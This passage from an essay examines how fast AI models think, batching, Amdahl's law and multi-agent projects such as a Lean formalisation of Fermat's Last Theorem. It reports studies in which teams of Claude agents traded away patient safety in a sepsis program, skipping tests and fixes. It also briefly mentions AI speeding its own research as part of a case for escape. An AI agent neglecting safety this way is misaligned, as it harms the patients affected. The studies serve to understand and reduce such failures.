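This would not explain why people follow only one train of thought at a time. A system with two streams could track two rows of cups at once, working through the steps for each row in order. Theories that attribute the single stream to a shared workspace need a different reason for it. The mathematics also doesn't determine how long each step has to take.

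## Running machines faster and in many copies

How long each step takes depends on the hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. This is a claim about what physics permits, and the language models of late 2026 are far slower than that.

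### Language models on the human scale

On 30 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed models that write 100 tokens a second. A token is about four characters of English, and each character carries about one bit, so such a model produces about 400 bits per second. An expert typist produces about ten bits per second by the same measure.

| Model | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Ability score |
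|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 320 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 83 | 330 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 390 | 58 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 681 | 2,700 | 18 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 6,700 | Not rated |

The leading models wrote 30 to 40 times as fast as the typist and eight to ten times as fast as people speak. K2 Horizon already thinks at kilobits per second, like the machines Zheng and Meister describe, but it is far less capable than the leading models.

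These speeds leave out the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 took 644 seconds to begin answering. A 500-token answer would take about 5 seconds more and carry about 2,000 bits, so the rate over the full 649 seconds is about 3 bits per second, less than a third of the typist's. GPT-6 Astra's rate is about 8 bits per second at its highest setting. At medium effort, it begins answering within four seconds and its rate is about 160 bits per second.

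The typist is only copying, though, and a person with a hard question might think for a day before writing those 400 words. The models produce hundreds of bits per second if we count their reasoning tokens, but the slowest settings fall below the human rate if we leave those tokens out. Nobody has a similar count of the steps in a person's silent thought, so we can't say how many times faster the models think.

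By 23 November, Artificial Analysis was reporting speed in minutes per task instead of tokens per second. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest ability score, took 41.5 minutes at its highest setting, while Beam 1.0, a much weaker model, took 1.9 minutes.

### What slows a single stream

A model uses its weights, the connection strengths it learned in training, for every token it writes. Suppose each token uses 100 billion weights of one byte each, and the chip's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, roughly what leading AI chips offered in 2025. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 80 tokens a second.

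The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 200 billion operations. A chip that performs 4,000 trillion operations a second finishes them in 0.05 milliseconds and sits idle the rest of the time until more data arrives.

Splitting the weights among eight chips cuts the reading time to about 1.6 milliseconds, but the chips then have to exchange results within each layer. With 80 layers, two exchanges per layer and 10 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges add another 1.6 milliseconds. The model writes about 320 tokens a second, which is four times as fast as on one chip. With 64 chips, it would reach about 560, even if exchanges among 64 chips took no longer than among eight.

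The large model still has to produce its tokens in order, but a small, fast model can save some time by drafting the next few. If the small model drafts four tokens, the large model can check them all in one pass, which takes hardly longer than generating one. If the first three match what the large model would have generated, it keeps them and replaces the fourth with its own, so a single pass yields four tokens. Drafting works best on predictable text, which people also type faster.

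### One set of weights, many streams

A chip that has read a weight can use it for many separate streams of text before reading the next one. Engineers call this batching. Each stream needs its own working state, mainly the results that attention has stored for earlier tokens. If that state takes up 1 gigabyte per stream and the chip has to read it for every token, the example works out like this:

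| Streams | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 GB | 12.6 ms | 79 | 79 |
| 10 | 110 GB | 13.8 ms | 73 | 730 |
| 100 | 200 GB | 25 ms | 40 | 4,000 |

A hundred streams together produce about fifty times as much text as one, though each runs at half the speed. Longer texts reduce the gain because they need more working state. Designs that use different weights for different tokens also reduce it, because the streams then share fewer weights.

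Faster output for one customer therefore tends to leave less for the others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens at normal speed and $80 in a fast mode up to 2.5 times as fast. Smaller batches are a likely reason for the higher price. Fable 5.1 wrote 65 tokens a second at its highest setting in October, and Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that version 5.2 is up to 30 percent faster. Fast mode might therefore reach about 210 tokens, or 840 bits, per second.

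Batching also avoids the conflict that makes a single network do tasks one at a time. A person who names the colour of the ink while pressing a key for the printed word has trouble because both tasks activate the same code for words. Two streams in a batch also share this code, because they use the same weights. But their activity stays separate, so one can name the colour while the other picks the key, and the tasks don't interfere.

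Ravi and colleagues warned that using a separate copy of the network for each task would require more memory and computation with each added task. Batching avoids most of the extra memory because all streams share one stored set of weights, but each stream still needs its own computation.

A brain can't run in many copies, because its connection strengths are part of the circuit that does the work and it has no quick way to copy them to a second circuit. In this respect, the need to do tasks in turn is a limit of brains, which machines avoid by running separate streams at once. But similar items can still interfere within each stream, and one stream's results reach another only if a person or program passes them on.

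### How much faster a project gets

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a share p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for deliveries. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast as before. If only 50 of the 100 days were spent thinking, the project would still take 50.5 days.

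| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 9.2 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |

The formula also applies to copies, where p is the share of the work that can be divided and s is the number of copies.

Amdahl's law assumes that people do a project the same way as before, but better thinking can also reduce the time spent waiting. Mediasat reports that Fable 5.2 and the circuit-board maker Diode designed a home voice assistant, a USB speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, and that all three worked without electrical changes. A factory still takes just as long to make a board, but a design that works the first time avoids a second round of manufacturing.

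### Proofs that people thought would take years

Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Nearly all of this work is thinking and writing, so it suits fast machines, and much of it can be divided among many copies.

The classification of the finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its proof is 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, one contributor called it hopeless to get people to formalise something so long. But the contributor thought AI might soon do it decently, because the arguments need far less theory than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

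In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected the formalization to take years. Dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems and writing 13 million lines of Lean. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

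The agents produced about six billion tokens, an average of 6,300 a second. A single stream at 80 tokens a second would have needed almost two and a half years to produce that much text, and an expert typist working without a break would need 76 years to type it. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, the output alone would have cost $300,000.

Speed and numbers alone were not enough. Anthropic reports that early teams of agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They made progress once they used Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the theorem statements and their dependencies. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that built it, the platform divides a project into "missions" that people and agents can work on in parallel. It also stores a plain-language description of every statement, so an agent can search for a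 result instead of proving it again.

A map of statements lets agents work in parallel even on steps that depend on each other. If theorem C depends on theorem B, one agent can prove C from the statement of B while another is still trying to prove B, though the work on C may be wasted if B turns out to be false. This would not work for the list of cup swaps, because nobody can state the result of the first half before working it out.

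The work also got faster as the map grew. The total was about 2,100 theorems on the second day, according to Anthropic's log of the run, and the agents averaged about 3,000 a day after that. The larger map may have helped by giving the agents more statements to work on at the same time.

Two months later, 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents formalised the theorem again in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. If the first team had 50 agents and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would imply that about 99.9 percent of the work could be divided among agents. But the model was newer and faster, and the first proof was already public, so the true share could be quite different.

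Other large projects have worked without a detailed plan for every agent. Agents at Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. An Axiom staff member told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that the company imposed a loose hierarchy and the agents found parallel tasks for themselves. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote, for $20,000, a 100,000-line program that can compile the Linux operating system. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days.

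Agents in these projects can test their work automatically. Lean rejects a faulty proof, and a compiler that fails to build Linux is wrong, so agents can rely on each other's finished work. Adding copies may help less where no such test exists.

Copies also help when a question has several independent parts. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a lead agent sent other agents to search in different directions. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, the system beat a single agent by more than 90 percent in the company's own tests, largely because it used more computing power. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and was less suitable for work such as programming, where the steps often depend on each other.

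### When nobody looks after the whole

Dividing a job can also leave part of it undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them to reach 95 percent, which would have brought the average cost across all patients to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how each group settled the conflict rather than how well it programmed.

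Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, where the agents built a program to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

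Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, or to fix it when they discovered that it missed patients. In the sepsis task, the single agent led by an average of 24 points across the five models, but by only 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

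This calculation can't establish the cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them, and relied on another Claude model to find them in the transcripts. The explanation also worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Their trials of different team structures are better evidence. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. Teams did better when they had both a written statement of the safety goals and one agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. With both, the sepsis teams did about as well as single agents on every model.

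In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight, but their computing budget was too small for all the jobs. The researchers' agents had to decide which jobs mattered most.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
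| One agent each, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

The percentages are the value of the completed jobs relative to the best possible schedule. Larger teams also left more agents idle. With Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen.

Letting agents message each other did not always help. In a test where Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, they succeeded 69.5 percent of the time with messaging and 81 percent of the time without it. The agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes and a shared calendar, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

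Much of this loss was avoidable. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent without those instructions. In the computing test, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent after the addition of a lead agent told to maximise the total value. Some of the original loss came from giving the agents different people to serve, so the loss would be smaller for copies working on one project.

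The remedies that worked gave one or all of the agents a view of the whole job. The map of theorems did the same for the Fermat team. Conscious access has a similar role in the brain, according to global workspace theory. Machines can run many more streams than a person can, but they still need somewhere to combine the results. Paliskara and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks across 260 set-ups. There was less to gain from dividing the work on those tasks.

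### Copies that make the same choice

A hundred copies of one model are more likely to agree on a wrong answer than a hundred people, some of whom may notice what the others have missed. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

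Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* describes a similar failure. In this 2026 experiment, nine jobs were waiting, and identical agents could choose an option with room for six or one with room for two. In all 24 runs where they saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger option, so the group completed six jobs instead of a possible eight. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private random number and sending those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller option. With nine agents, this rule would send about two there without any discussion.

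Random numbers can make copies try different known options, but they don't produce an idea that none of the copies would otherwise have had. Engineers can give copies different information or instructions, or combine several models, though using several models loses some of the saving from sharing one set of weights.

### Speeding up AI research

AI research matters especially to the case for escape because machines that speed it up help to build their own successors. Language models can write code quickly, but coding is only part of the research. If it took a quarter of researchers' time and became 50 times faster, with everything else unchanged, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.3. If it took half their time, the factor would be almost 2. If engineers then produced much more code, some of it might also be less useful than what they wrote when every line took effort.

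Faster thinking doesn't directly shorten experiments, so they limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose a team spends eight days planning a change and writing the code, ten days training a model to test it, and two days studying the results. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the cycle drops from 20 days to 10.1. To go much faster, the team has to train less. If it finds a method that gives the same answer from half the training, the cycle drops to 5.1 days, about a quarter of the original time.

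Copies of a model can plan many experiments at once, but running them takes computing power that the experiments also need. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running agents and training models. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for research in which the model changes something, measures the effect and tries again. Each round of such work takes at least as long as the measurement, which may be a minute or, if it requires a training run, several weeks.

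More thought before each experiment could still save a lot of computing power, for example by showing that a small test would be enough or that someone had already answered the question. The saving depends on how many experiments fail for reasons a careful researcher could have foreseen. Nobody can calculate the overall rate of progress from a gain in coding speed without knowing this and how researchers divide their time between thinking and waiting.

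### Better equipment or a higher intelligence

Some critics object that a machine with more speed, memory and copies of itself would still think as people do, but do more of it in the same time. They argue that a patient person could eventually follow anything it worked out, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence a higher kind, even if fast machines with bad instructions could do a great deal of harm.

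If Anyone Builds It replies that equipment may be enough. Groups of people have often dominated others through modest advantages in technology and planning, as the Spanish conquistadors did, although their brains were no different. Disease and local allies also helped the conquistadors, so the example doesn't show how much technology and planning achieved alone. Anthropic similarly attributes the growing power of human societies mainly to their ability to coordinate, not to changes in individual people.

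Having more memory or time can also change what someone is able to discover. Cantlon and Piantadosi's learner with room for three items never detected the repetition in ABAB, however long it was given. Limited memory is less of a barrier for people because they can use paper, but their time is limited too. Mathematicians had Lean check Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem instead of reading it all themselves, which would take one person about 450 days at one line a second for eight hours a day.

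Critics can also cite the proof, because its ideas came from people. It follows a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page argument, and many of its 13 million lines spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. Its length shows how much work the agents did, but isn't evidence that they had thoughts beyond human understanding.

Speed can't make up for a poor way of representing a problem. A dog whose brain ran a million times faster would still not learn algebra. The early Fermat agents lost track of the project despite their speed, and recovered when they got a better way to organise what they had done. But a faster learner can try more ways of representing a problem in the time available, so speed may help it find a better one.
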